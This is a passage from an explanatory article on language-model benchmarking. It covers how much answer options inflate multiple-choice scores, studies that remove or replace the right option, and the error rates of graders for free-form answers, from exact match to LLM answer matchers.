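To separate exploitation of the options from plain luck, Raman and colleagues worked out what each model would score if it kept its free answers and guessed blindly wherever these were wrong. With four options, that is

$$p_{\text{expected}} = 0.75\,p_{\text{free}} + 0.25$$

which is the know-or-guess formula with the free-answer accuracy in place of the share of questions known. The exploitation gap is the actual multiple-choice score minus $p_{\text{expected}}$. A model that gets 40 percent right without options should reach 55 percent by guessing. If it scores 75 percent, the gap is 20 points.

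The first version reports that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 20 to 30 points higher with options than without, and that reasoning models gained even more. The revised version puts the gap for large models at 30 to 40 points. Blind guessing explains only part of this gap, since it would add 15 points for a model that scores 40 percent without options. After guessing was accounted for, most of the leading open reasoning models still had a larger gap than any non-reasoning model. Some small models did worse with options than without because the wrong options misled them.

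Picking the option nearest to their own answer explains little of what reasoning models gain from seeing the options. Among questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without, the right option was the one closest to its wrong free answer only about 23 percent of the time. For two small Gemma models from Google, the share was above 80 percent. So the small models mostly used the options to correct near misses, while the reasoning models gained mostly in other ways, such as elimination and working backwards.

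Having models answer first and pick an option afterwards tests this more directly, since they can't work backwards from options they haven't seen. But models often failed to match their own answer to the right option. Qwen2.5-32B chose the wrong letter in 67.5 percent of the cases where its free answer had been right. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the later pick was right. Even with this generous rule, the three largest non-reasoning models scored higher when they saw the options from the start. So did the Qwen3 models, which can reason but had to make their later pick without doing so, and their gap was wider. Reasoning models that could reason again before picking did better than in standard multiple choice, which Raman and colleagues attribute to the extra computation.

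This is the best evidence that models use the options when they can also read the question, but the method may inflate the gap in two ways. A program graded the free answers by looking for the result in a set place and comparing numbers or formulas, so it could mark a right answer in an unusual form as wrong. This also limited the comparison to questions answered with a number or formula, where checking an option is often easier than finding the answer. The models were all open, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the size of the gap for today's leading systems is unknown.

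Other studies disagree about which models benefit most from answer options. When *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* made elimination harder by pooling the options of several questions, the weakest models lost the most. In that design the right answer stays on the list, so a strong model that recognises it keeps its score, whereas Raman and colleagues removed the list altogether. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better without options on a test of reasoning about what the characters in a story believe. With options, they tended to stop following the story and search for reasons to support one option or another. Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored higher with options (55.7 percent) than without them (51.0 percent).

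The 2026 ICML version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake. It also reports that making the wrong options harder does not reliably close the gap.

### Taking the right answer off the list

A model that works out the answer should notice when it is missing from the options. Several researchers have therefore replaced the right option with some form of "none of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2 to 28.5 percent. *None of the Others* (2025) tested models on MMLU and a set of Spanish exam questions in both English and Spanish. The models lost between 10 and 92.5 percent of their original accuracy, and several scored below chance.

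*None of the Others* attributes falls that deep to memorisation. But a score below chance means that a model avoids the "none" option, perhaps because that option is rarely right in ordinary tests. A model with that habit would do badly even on questions it had solved. In a test where "none" is always right, a model that always chose it would get full marks.

Raman and colleagues built their version to neutralise both habits. On a four-option test, "No other option is correct" replaces the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always picks it scores 25 percent. Reasoning models first answered freely, then saw the options and reasoned again. Most scored 10 to 20 points lower when the list included this option than when it had only ordinary ones.

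The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost such points by choosing distractors. When "none" was the right choice, the model picked it only 58 percent of the time and chose a distractor the other 42 percent. It did not pick "none" carelessly, since 85 percent of its "none" answers were right. Some of the misses may be the fault of the question. Raman and colleagues note that a question can have a best answer without having a strictly correct one, and once the best answer is removed, the next best is a defensible choice.

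When the researchers deleted the question, most models still beat chance on many of the benchmarks written as multiple choice. On benchmarks converted from free answers, they often scored below chance, probably because the distractors are mistakes that models tend to favour. Adding the "none" option moved scores towards chance from both directions, as expected if the option makes clues in the other options less useful.

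An even harsher test leaves out both the right answer and any "none" option, so the only correct response is to reject the list. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues did this in *Wait, that's not an option* with questions on arithmetic, specialist knowledge and medical decisions. Models given later training to make them helpful to users often picked one of the wrong options. Models without that training refused more often, and the larger ones did better.

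## How far do scores fall when the options are removed?

Removing the options takes away all the help they give a model, whether through lucky guesses, elimination or working backwards. Researchers can measure this help by testing the same model on the same questions with and without options. In most published comparisons, scores fall by 20 to 45 percentage points without the options. This drop is a fair measure of what the options contribute only if researchers have checked that the questions still make sense without them and that the grader accepts right answers.

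### Medical exam questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared the two formats on 2,576 four-option medical questions, of which 1,273 come from the American licensing exam, 1,000 from Indian entrance exams for medical specialists and 303 from MedBullets, a question bank that doctors use to prepare for exams. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. When the options were removed, the models answered in their own words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the reference answer. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

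| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
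| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| Mean | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Every model scored much lower without options, by too much for the drop to be a sampling accident. The Indian questions, which mostly ask for a single fact, had the largest average drop, from 76.3 to 40.7 percent. The average fell from 88.0 to 59.3 percent on the American licensing exam and from 78.0 to 49.6 percent on MedBullets.

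This comparison excludes a fourth benchmark, PubMedQA. Its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so a model has the same three choices whether or not the prompt lists them. Including it would have reduced the average drop to 25.4 points.

### How much of the medical drop is luck

The know-or-guess model gives a first estimate of how much luck contributed. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not make this calculation, but it can be made from their averages. With four options, an accuracy of 82.3 percent becomes 76.4 percent after correcting for chance. Luck therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 31-point drop, leaving about 25 that guessing does not explain.

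Of 100 questions, the average model can answer about 51 without the options and about 25 more only when it sees them. It guesses on the remaining 24 and gets 6 right.

Raman and colleagues calculate in the other direction, starting from the score without options. A model that knows 50.9 percent of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest would score 63.2 percent, so luck would add 12 points. This method attributes more of the gap to luck because it assumes the model guesses on every question it cannot answer unaided, including those the options would have helped it solve. Even so, luck does not explain 19 points of the gap.

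The same formula does explain another of the study's results. Each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. Guessing has this effect because the weaker model has more questions to guess on. With four options, guessing should shrink any lead by a quarter, and three quarters of 13.4 is about 10.1.

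The formula correctly predicts the larger models' 10-point lead but underestimates both groups' scores. From the results without options, it predicts that the larger models would average 68.2 percent with options and the smaller ones 58.2 percent. They actually averaged 87.3 and 77.3 percent, about 19 points more than knowledge and blind guessing would give them. Beyond making lucky guesses possible, the options seem to have helped both groups about equally.

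This match holds only on average. With options, Qwen's larger model was predicted to lead by about 11 points but led by 6, while Meta's was predicted to lead by about 17 but led by 22. Six pairs is also a small sample. The widening of the lead is no longer statistically significant under the stricter of Nananukul and Kejriwal's two corrections for multiple tests. It also disappears when they compare the odds of a right answer instead of percentages, because scores with options are already close to the maximum.

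### Calculations in atmospheric science

Numerical answers make it easier to rule out the other explanations. Ran and colleagues, who built the benchmark AtmosCoder-Bench, made their comparison on the 670 atmospheric problems from another group's benchmark. With the options hidden, the model had to write a short program to compute the answer, and the researchers ran the program and graded its result.

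They then removed two possible causes of the gap. To allow for luck, they corrected the multiple-choice scores for chance. To allow for strict marking, they accepted any computed result within 20 percent of the reference answer, although their usual limit is 5 percent. The gap remained large for all six models:

| Model | With options | With options, corrected for chance | Computed answer, within 20% | Remaining gap in points | Gap without defective questions |
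|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 | not available |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 | not available |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 | not available |

The last column shows the effect of a third control, for errors in the benchmark itself. The 670 problems come from 67 templates, each filled with ten sets of numbers. Two models audited every template for flaws. Two models, one of which was also an auditor, solved each template without seeing the reference answer. Ran and colleagues counted a template as defective only if both auditors flagged it and the two solvers either agreed on an answer that differed from the reference or disagreed with each other. A final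 check cleared two templates whose reference answers were right but in another unit, which left 19 defective templates.

Dropping those templates raised computed-answer scores by 6 to 18 points and multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. A faulty reference answer lowers scores more in the open format because a model that computes the right value gets no credit. When the options are shown, a model whose result is not among them often picks the nearest one, which may be the recorded answer. Some models wrote that their result was not among the options and chose one anyway.

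Defective questions account for 8 to 15 points of the gap in the three models that Ran and colleagues could check. They could not check the other three because those models' multiple-choice scores came from the benchmark's original publication, which gives only a total for all 670 problems.

Some of the remaining gap isn't due to removing the options. A few problems ask for several quantities, and a program must get all of them right, whereas a model that would have got one wrong can still earn full credit by choosing the correct letter. The model must also write a program that runs. Ran and colleagues tested the effect of programming by having six model configurations answer their 436 problems both by program and in ordinary prose. The scores differed by only about three points, so programming probably lowers the stronger models' scores slightly. For the weakest models, the gap is best treated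 as an upper limit on the effect of the format.

### Questions that people had checked

In medicine and many other subjects, the main worry about removing the options is that a question may not make sense without them. In 2024, Myrzakhan and colleagues used a language model to screen out questions that depend on their options. Models still scored lower on the remaining questions without the options.

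Two researchers on Chandak and colleagues' team read all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and kept the 126 that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. The team then compared 17 models on these questions with and without options. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60 percent without them. Vague questions can't have caused this drop, because the comparison excludes them.

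Lucky guesses account for a noticeable share of the drop, though. If a model scores 80 percent with options and 60 percent without, correcting for chance lowers the first score to 73 percent and leaves a gap of 13 points. That is about half the 25 points left in the medical study, where Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step for removing questions that need their options. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ, but it suggests that vague questions inflate the medical drop.

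### What explains the rest

The most obvious explanation for the remaining gap is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A doctor who can't recall the name of a rare syndrome may recognise it on a list, and the same may be true of a language model. Nananukul and Kejriwal favour this explanation, along with the model's ability to rule out implausible options. Easier recognition would explain why scores fell most on questions that ask for a single fact.

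But short factual questions also suffer most from losing their options, and models can then fail them for reasons unrelated to recall, as two of the Indian exam questions show. One is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The reference answer is CRISPR, but zinc-finger nucleases are also one, and a model that named them would not match the reference. Another is "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody can answer without a list of statements to choose from.

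Options also show how much detail the question writer wants. In one answer that the veterinarian reviewed, the model gave the cause as DNA damage, while the reference answer specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. If the options list four kinds of DNA damage, the model has to choose one of them.

Errors in the reference answers probably add to the medical drop too. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of their questions, mostly those that the models got wrong most often or answered differently from one another. After a second review, 125 were still judged wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to an equally good alternative answer. Removing these raised the multiple-choice scores by two to three points. If the pattern in atmospheric science carries over, the free-answer scores would have risen more.

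Some of the drop may come from models reasoning less. In the medical study, they used far fewer tokens per question without options, even allowing for the shorter prompts. Token use fell most, to roughly a tenth, in the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B, which also had the three largest drops in accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that MedGemma, which Google trained on medical data, depends more on the options than general models do, but shorter reasoning could also explain its larger drops. On MedBullets alone, the smaller MedGemma model's drop of 28.4 points was exactly average.

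Memory of the exam questions explains the drop poorly. Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Depending on the model, they succeeded on 9 to 27 percent of questions. If the options mainly triggered memories of the test, removing them should have lowered accuracy most on the questions a model could reconstruct. Instead, accuracy fell by 25.5 points on those questions, from 88.4 to 62.9 percent, and by 32.6 points on the others, from 81.0 to 48.4 percent. Reconstruction is a rough sign of memory, however. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions, and both judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge.

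The three comparisons support the view that options raise scores by more than lucky guessing would, most clearly where the researchers checked the questions. The effect is 12 to 27 points on the atmospheric problems for the three models with checked questions, and roughly similar on GPQA Diamond for a typical strong model. The medical figure of 25 points probably overstates what the options alone contribute.

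### Do the models keep their order?

If every model lost the same 30 points, the drop would matter little to someone choosing between them. In the medical study, the order changed moderately. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without options, calculated from the published scores, is 0.82. The top four models kept their places, while MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh.

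This order is fairly stable, but some gaps between models change a lot. MedGemma 27B led Mistral Large 3 by 1.2 points with options, which is within the margin of error, and trailed it by 8.6 points without them. It went from 8.7 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B to 1.4 points behind, so the two are about equal when they have to write their own answers.

The atmospheric problems show a clearer reversal, in which DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and lost to it by 7 when both had to compute the answer. After the defective questions were removed, DeepSeek still led by 4 points with options and trailed by 9 without them. The remaining 480 problems come from only 48 templates, so the exact sizes of these leads are uncertain.

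Chandak and colleagues also found changes in rank, some of them statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell sharply when the options were removed. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 also fell. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues think this is plausible because developers optimise these models for conversation. The grader is unlikely to have caused the changes, since replacing it with either of two other models did not change the ranks significantly.

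Model rankings with and without options agreed least on questions about pictures. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models that accept both images and text. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 on V\*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, two sets of questions about high-resolution images. On A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about everyday pictures, it was 0.09, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

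The figure for A-OKVQA may reflect punctuation more than the ability to recognise answers. Rosenthal and colleagues varied the labels and punctuation of the options in 48 ways, none of which changed the meaning. Switching between two of these formats moved LLaVA-OV from second-to-last place to first on A-OKVQA and changed its accuracy by almost 50 points. One cause is that the software that splits text into tokens can fuse an opening bracket and the letter after it into a single token. The model then never receives the letter on its own, and several models do much worse. A multiple-choice ranking that depends on brackets can't be expected to match any other ranking. The free-answer scores may also be unreliable, because a language model graded the answers and the researchers did not systematically check its grades.

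In a further test, Rosenthal and colleagues gave each model its own free answer along with the options and asked it to choose. Most models scored higher than they had with free answers, but this did not consistently restore the original ranking. Choosing an option seems to involve a separate skill that varies between models.

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,080 questions about audio recordings lasting from ten minutes to almost three hours, each posed both with four options and as an open question. The difference between the two scores does not isolate the effect of removing the options, because the open questions have a more demanding marking scheme. A multiple-choice answer earns one point or nothing, while an open answer earns partial credit for each item on a list of criteria, including supporting details and, for some items, the right moment in the recording.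 A model could therefore name the right answer to an open question and still lose marks for leaving out a detail.

The two formats appear to agree better in exams for people. Rodriguez (2003), in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 correlations from 29 studies in which the same people answered both kinds of question. After correcting for random error in each test, he found a correlation close to 1 when both formats used the same question text, and a lower one when the questions differed, particularly when the open ones were essays.

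This result concerns the order of test-takers, so their scores could still drop a lot without options. If every student lost 30 points, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlation is also corrected for random error, which means it estimates how well the formats would agree if neither test had any. Rankings of AI models have not been corrected this way, and leading models often score so close together that a little noise can swap them.

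Even so, the human evidence is a poor guide to the models. Students who take the same exam have mostly learned in similar ways, so their abilities to recognise and to produce an answer may develop together. Developers train their models on different mixtures of material, some of it full of multiple-choice questions. MedGemma 27B lost 37.6 points and Mistral Large 3 lost 27.8, a difference that a correlation near 1 would rule out.

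### When options hurt

Removing the options lowers scores on average, but models do better without them on some questions. Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats question by question, using the model Qwen2.5-7B and the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Agreement between the multiple-choice results and the correctness of the free answers was only 0.26 on Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the answer on its own. In the other 15 percent, it produced the right answer on its own but picked a wrong option from the list.

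Such losses can outweigh the gains on some kinds of question, as they did for reasoning models on the story questions in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. The options in those questions add no facts, because the story contains everything the model needs. On a medical question, the options may supply the name of the right drug when the model can't recall it.

A model may also fail to correct a mistake when its answer isn't among the options. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question about nitrogen gas that doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The question asks for the total change in entropy, a measure of disorder. The answer is 0 because the gas gains exactly as much entropy as its surroundings lose. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. When given ten options, including 0, it repeated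 the calculation, found no match and chose 3.2 as the closest.

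## How is a free-form answer graded, and how often is the grader wrong?

The scores without options in the last section all depend on a grader, usually a program or a language model, that marked each free-form answer right or wrong. A grader can mark a right answer wrong (a false negative), which lowers the model's score, or mark a wrong answer right (a false positive), which raises it. A grader that makes equally many of each error produces the correct accuracy, even if it misjudges many individual answers.

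### One answer in four wordings

Suppose a test asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 10:50 and arrives at 12:20. The reference answer is "90 minutes". Four models give this answer, each in a different wording, and a fifth answers "80 minutes". The table shows how five kinds of program would mark them. One program uses an alias list, a set of wordings that the question writer approved in advance, which here are "90 minutes", "90 min" and "1.5 hours".

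| Response | Exact match | Alias list | Contains the reference | Word overlap (token F1) | Symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | accepts | accepts | accepts | 1.00 | accepts |
| The journey takes 90 minutes. | rejects | rejects | accepts | 0.67 | accepts, if it can find the quantity |
| 1.5 hours | rejects | accepts | rejects | 0.00 | accepts, if it knows the units |
| An hour and a half | rejects | rejects | rejects | 0.00 | rejects |
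| 80 minutes (wrong) | rejects | rejects | rejects | 0.50 | rejects |

Exact match compares the response with the reference character by character. Most versions first put both texts in lower case and strip punctuation and articles such as "the". "90 Minutes." then matches "90 minutes", but a correct answer in different words still fails. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured the errors on short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Two models, told to answer concisely, gave 115 answers that human annotators judged right and 26 that they judged wrong. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 48 of the right ones, or 42 percent.

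An alias list covers only the variants that the question writer thought of. If it includes "1.5 hours" but not "an hour and a half", the grader marks the second answer wrong. Normalisation can also make the grader accept wrong answers. If the program strips the decimal point, "1.5 hours" becomes "15 hours", and a model that answers 15 hours is marked correct.

A looser rule accepts any response that contains the reference answer. In Feng and colleagues' sample, it cut the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. In the train example, it would accept "190 minutes" because that contains the characters "90 minutes".

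Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the response:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference answer is "90 minutes", the response "The journey takes 90 minutes" has four words after normalisation, two of which are in the reference, so precision $P$ is one half, recall $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is about 0.67. The wrong answer "80 minutes" scores 0.50 because it shares the word "minutes", while the right answer "1.5 hours" scores zero, so no pass mark can separate right answers from wrong ones here.

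Word overlap with the reference answer loosely tracks correctness. In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared overlap with the verdicts of their grader, Claude Sonnet 5. Accepted answers contained on average 71 percent of the reference answer's words, weighted by rarity, and rejected answers contained 21 percent. But in about one in six random pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer, the rejected one has the larger overlap.

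Word overlap is too unreliable for comparing models, as Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Case Law*, a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law with official answers from the National Fire Agency. When given the relevant legal texts, Qwen3-8B scored 39.0 and GPT-4o 26.5 against the official answers on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Yet when GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing their content, it accepted 59 percent of its own and only 18 percent of Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o might have favoured its own answers, but people who checked its verdicts on them found it too harsh.

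Symbolic comparison, which uses the rules of algebra to check whether two expressions are equal, suits mathematics but fails when the program can't read the response. In an example from Luong and colleagues, the reference is the set $(-\infty, -4) \cup (-4, \infty)$ and the response is "all real numbers except -4". The two mean the same, but a program that expects a formula can't read the sentence. FrontierMath avoids such cases by accepting only numbers and similar objects, but this rule narrows what a benchmark can test, and a model can still lose the point through a formatting mistake.

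A capable language model can understand all four wordings of the journey time. In answer matching, such a model, called the matcher, decides whether a response means the same as the reference answer. The matcher also needs to see the question, which can settle what a response means. For example, a bare "90" is right if the question asked for minutes.

A judge without a reference answer receives only the question and the response. It has to work out the length of the journey itself, and if it makes the same mistake as the fifth model, it accepts "80 minutes".

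### Why the reference answer matters

Chandak and colleagues argue that judging an answer without a reference is nearly as hard as answering the question. When a question has a single right answer, anyone who can always produce it can also check a response by comparing the two. A perfect checker can't necessarily answer the question, since it might have to test an enormous number of candidates to find the right one. But when the researchers showed Qwen models of various sizes each option separately and asked whether it was correct, the models judged all of a question's options correctly about as often as they answered correctly without options. A matcher, which compares the response with a reference answer, can mark a physics answer without knowing any physics, as long as it can recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

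The advantage disappears on tasks with many right answers. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, comparing each response with one recorded network would reject nearly all correct answers, but checking for a loop is easy.

To test the argument, Chandak and colleagues needed a measure of how well two graders agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading. If 70 percent of a model's answers are right, a useless grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70 percent of the time. Scott's pi corrects for this:

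$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p + q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p + q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that the two graders accept, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both accepted answers at random at their average rate. For the grader that accepts everything, the average rate is 0.85, $P_e$ is 0.745 and pi is about −0.18, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance.

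They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, using the verdicts of Math-Verify, a program that compares answers symbolically, as ground truth. Each method below either graded the model's free-form answers or gave it the same problems as multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
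| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |

DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small Qwen3 model, but it was a much worse grader than the small model when it did not have the reference answer. Giving it the reference raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98.

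Multiple choice scores low mainly because, as described in the last section, the model often picked the right option for problems it could not solve unaided. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the matcher's 52, but its pi was only 0.43 because it often credited the wrong problems.

MATH is easy for a matcher because its answers are numbers and formulas, which a program can already check. The case for answer matching depends on questions answered in words, where only people can supply the correct verdicts.

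### The human-graded study

Chandak and colleagues graded by hand about 1,600 free answers from four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. For MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, they had DeepSeek v3 score how well each question worked without its options, and kept the 5,500 with the highest scores. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each model. For GPQA Diamond, they gave all 198 questions to all four models, which produced 792 answers.

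Two members of the team then marked every answer independently. They compared it with the reference, used web search and calculators, and followed written rules. A numerical answer had to be within 1 percent of the reference, and an answer less specific than the reference failed. Marking took about a minute per answer on MMLU-Pro and about five minutes per question on GPQA Diamond, where each question had four answers to mark.

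The two annotators kept only the questions that both thought could be answered without the options and had only one right answer. This left 126 questions from GPQA Diamond, the ones used for the comparison in the last section, and 493 of the 800 from MMLU-Pro.

On these questions, matchers based on recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did almost as well. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80 percent of their mistakes were false positives. The researchers think such judges often accept an answer that looks right without examining it in depth. They saw no sign that matchers favoured answers from their own model, a known problem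 for judges without a reference.

The study is good evidence that a matcher can compare two texts as well as a careful non-specialist can. It can't show that the reference answers are right, because the human graders assumed they were. The study also excluded questions with several right answers, where comparison with a single reference should fail most often. The exclusions removed many of the law, psychology and history questions, so the result applies mostly to science and engineering. The study didn't test responses written to fool the grader, such as a vague answer or one that names several candidates.

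### Checks on graders in everyday use

Several benchmarks that use a language model as the grader report checking it on a smaller sample. In what they call an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 of the SimpleQA grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4 percent.

A second exercise on SimpleQA allows an estimate of the false negatives alone. To check the reference answers, the researchers had a person who had not worked on the questions answer 1,000 of them. The grader rejected 56 of the answers, but the researchers read these and found that 15 were right. The grader therefore wrongly rejected only about 1.6 percent of the right answers. But more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes, because this person got almost everything right and left few wrong answers to reject. For the same reason, a large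 share of a very strong model's recorded errors may be grading errors, even if the grader is accurate.

Luong and colleagues had people mark 800 solutions to the olympiad problems in IMO-AnswerBench and compared the marks with those of their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with an answer-matching prompt. The grader rejected 8 of the 525 right answers and accepted 1 of the 275 wrong ones, which lowered the measured accuracy from 65.6 percent to 64.8 percent. Agreement between the grader and the human markers, calculated from these counts as Scott's pi, is 0.98, similar to that of the matchers on MATH. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the two models that wrote the solutions, so the check is weaker evidence of how the grader treats the style of other developers' models.

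The medical study's check is weaker than it looks because the veterinarian who upheld 49 of 50 verdicts saw each verdict and the grader's reasoning before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The sample was also small. The veterinarian upheld all 25 rejections, but with so few, as many as one rejection in nine could still be wrong. At that rate the models' average score without options would be about 56 percent instead of 50.9, and the 31-point drop would shrink to about 26. Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked at answers that repeated one of the hidden options word for word. The grader accepted all 3,892 that matched the right option and rejected all 482 that matched a wrong one, but these were easy cases and only about a seventh of the answers it graded.

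Graders can also be tested on artificial cases. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, built 473 of them for a grader based on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, including right and wrong option letters, whole numbers off by one, the same formula in different notation, and blank answers. The grader's only mistakes were accepting 3 of the 100 blank answers. Gupta and colleagues also had a simple program in place to catch blanks before they reached the grader.

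They also ran the grader on 105 real answers. For 72 of these, a program could tell from the letter or the wording which option the answer named, and the grader's verdict matched the program's every time. The other 33 were worded too freely for a program to match to an option. Nobody checked the grader's verdicts on these, although they are the answers that need a language-model grader.

### When the reference leaves out a right answer

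Most of these checks assume the reference answer is correct. Feng and colleagues dropped that assumption in their main test. They sampled 998 answers that five older systems, including GPT-4, had given to questions from two trivia-style datasets. Two annotators labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 400, 384 were clearly right or wrong.

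The table gives the average credit that each grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones. For graders that return only right or wrong, these are the false negative and false positive rates. BEM and PEDANTS are small trained models that predict whether two answers are equivalent. The language model in the last two rows is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
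|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Contains a reference | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| PEDANTS | 16.4% | 31.8% |
| Language model with the references | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Language model with the references and looked-up facts | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Exact match did far worse here than on the concise answers, where it rejected 42 percent of the right ones. The language model that matched answers against the references rejected a fifth of the right answers, more than ten times the rate on IMO-AnswerBench.

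The difference comes mostly from the references. About 30 percent of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct. In one case from an earlier part of the study, the question asked where a river begins and ends, but the reference gave only the end. Other references were out of date. Even a perfect matcher will reject a correct answer that the reference omits, so a better model will not fix this.

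Looking up the facts does help. In FactForm, the method by Feng and colleagues in the last row of the table, a model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence the search. The model then writes a short note of the relevant facts. The grader accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the others against the note. This more than halved the credit withheld from right answers, at about four times the cost per answer.

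It also accepted more wrong answers, because a loosely worded note can seem to support one. Plain matching was more accurate on answers that the dataset already marked as correct. Feng and colleagues conclude that matching is hard to improve on where references are complete and current. SimpleQA's designers tried to meet that condition by writing questions with only one right answer, which probably explains much of the gap between their grader's error rate and this one.

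A language model used as a grader can also return no verdict. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra graded with the references, it left 8 to 13 percent of the answers unscored. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the same prompts, left about half a percent unscored. In earlier tests with DeepSeek, 79 to 89 percent of the answers it labeled impossible to judge were right. A benchmark that counts unscored answers as wrong therefore adds false negatives, mostly on the answers that were hardest to compare.

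### What grading errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the true accuracy, $n$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score $m$ is then

$$m = p(1 - n) + (1 - p)f$$

The legal benchmark supplies numbers for this. Two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers by hand, with the official answers and the relevant laws in front of them, and Chae and colleagues compared the marks with the verdicts of the grader:

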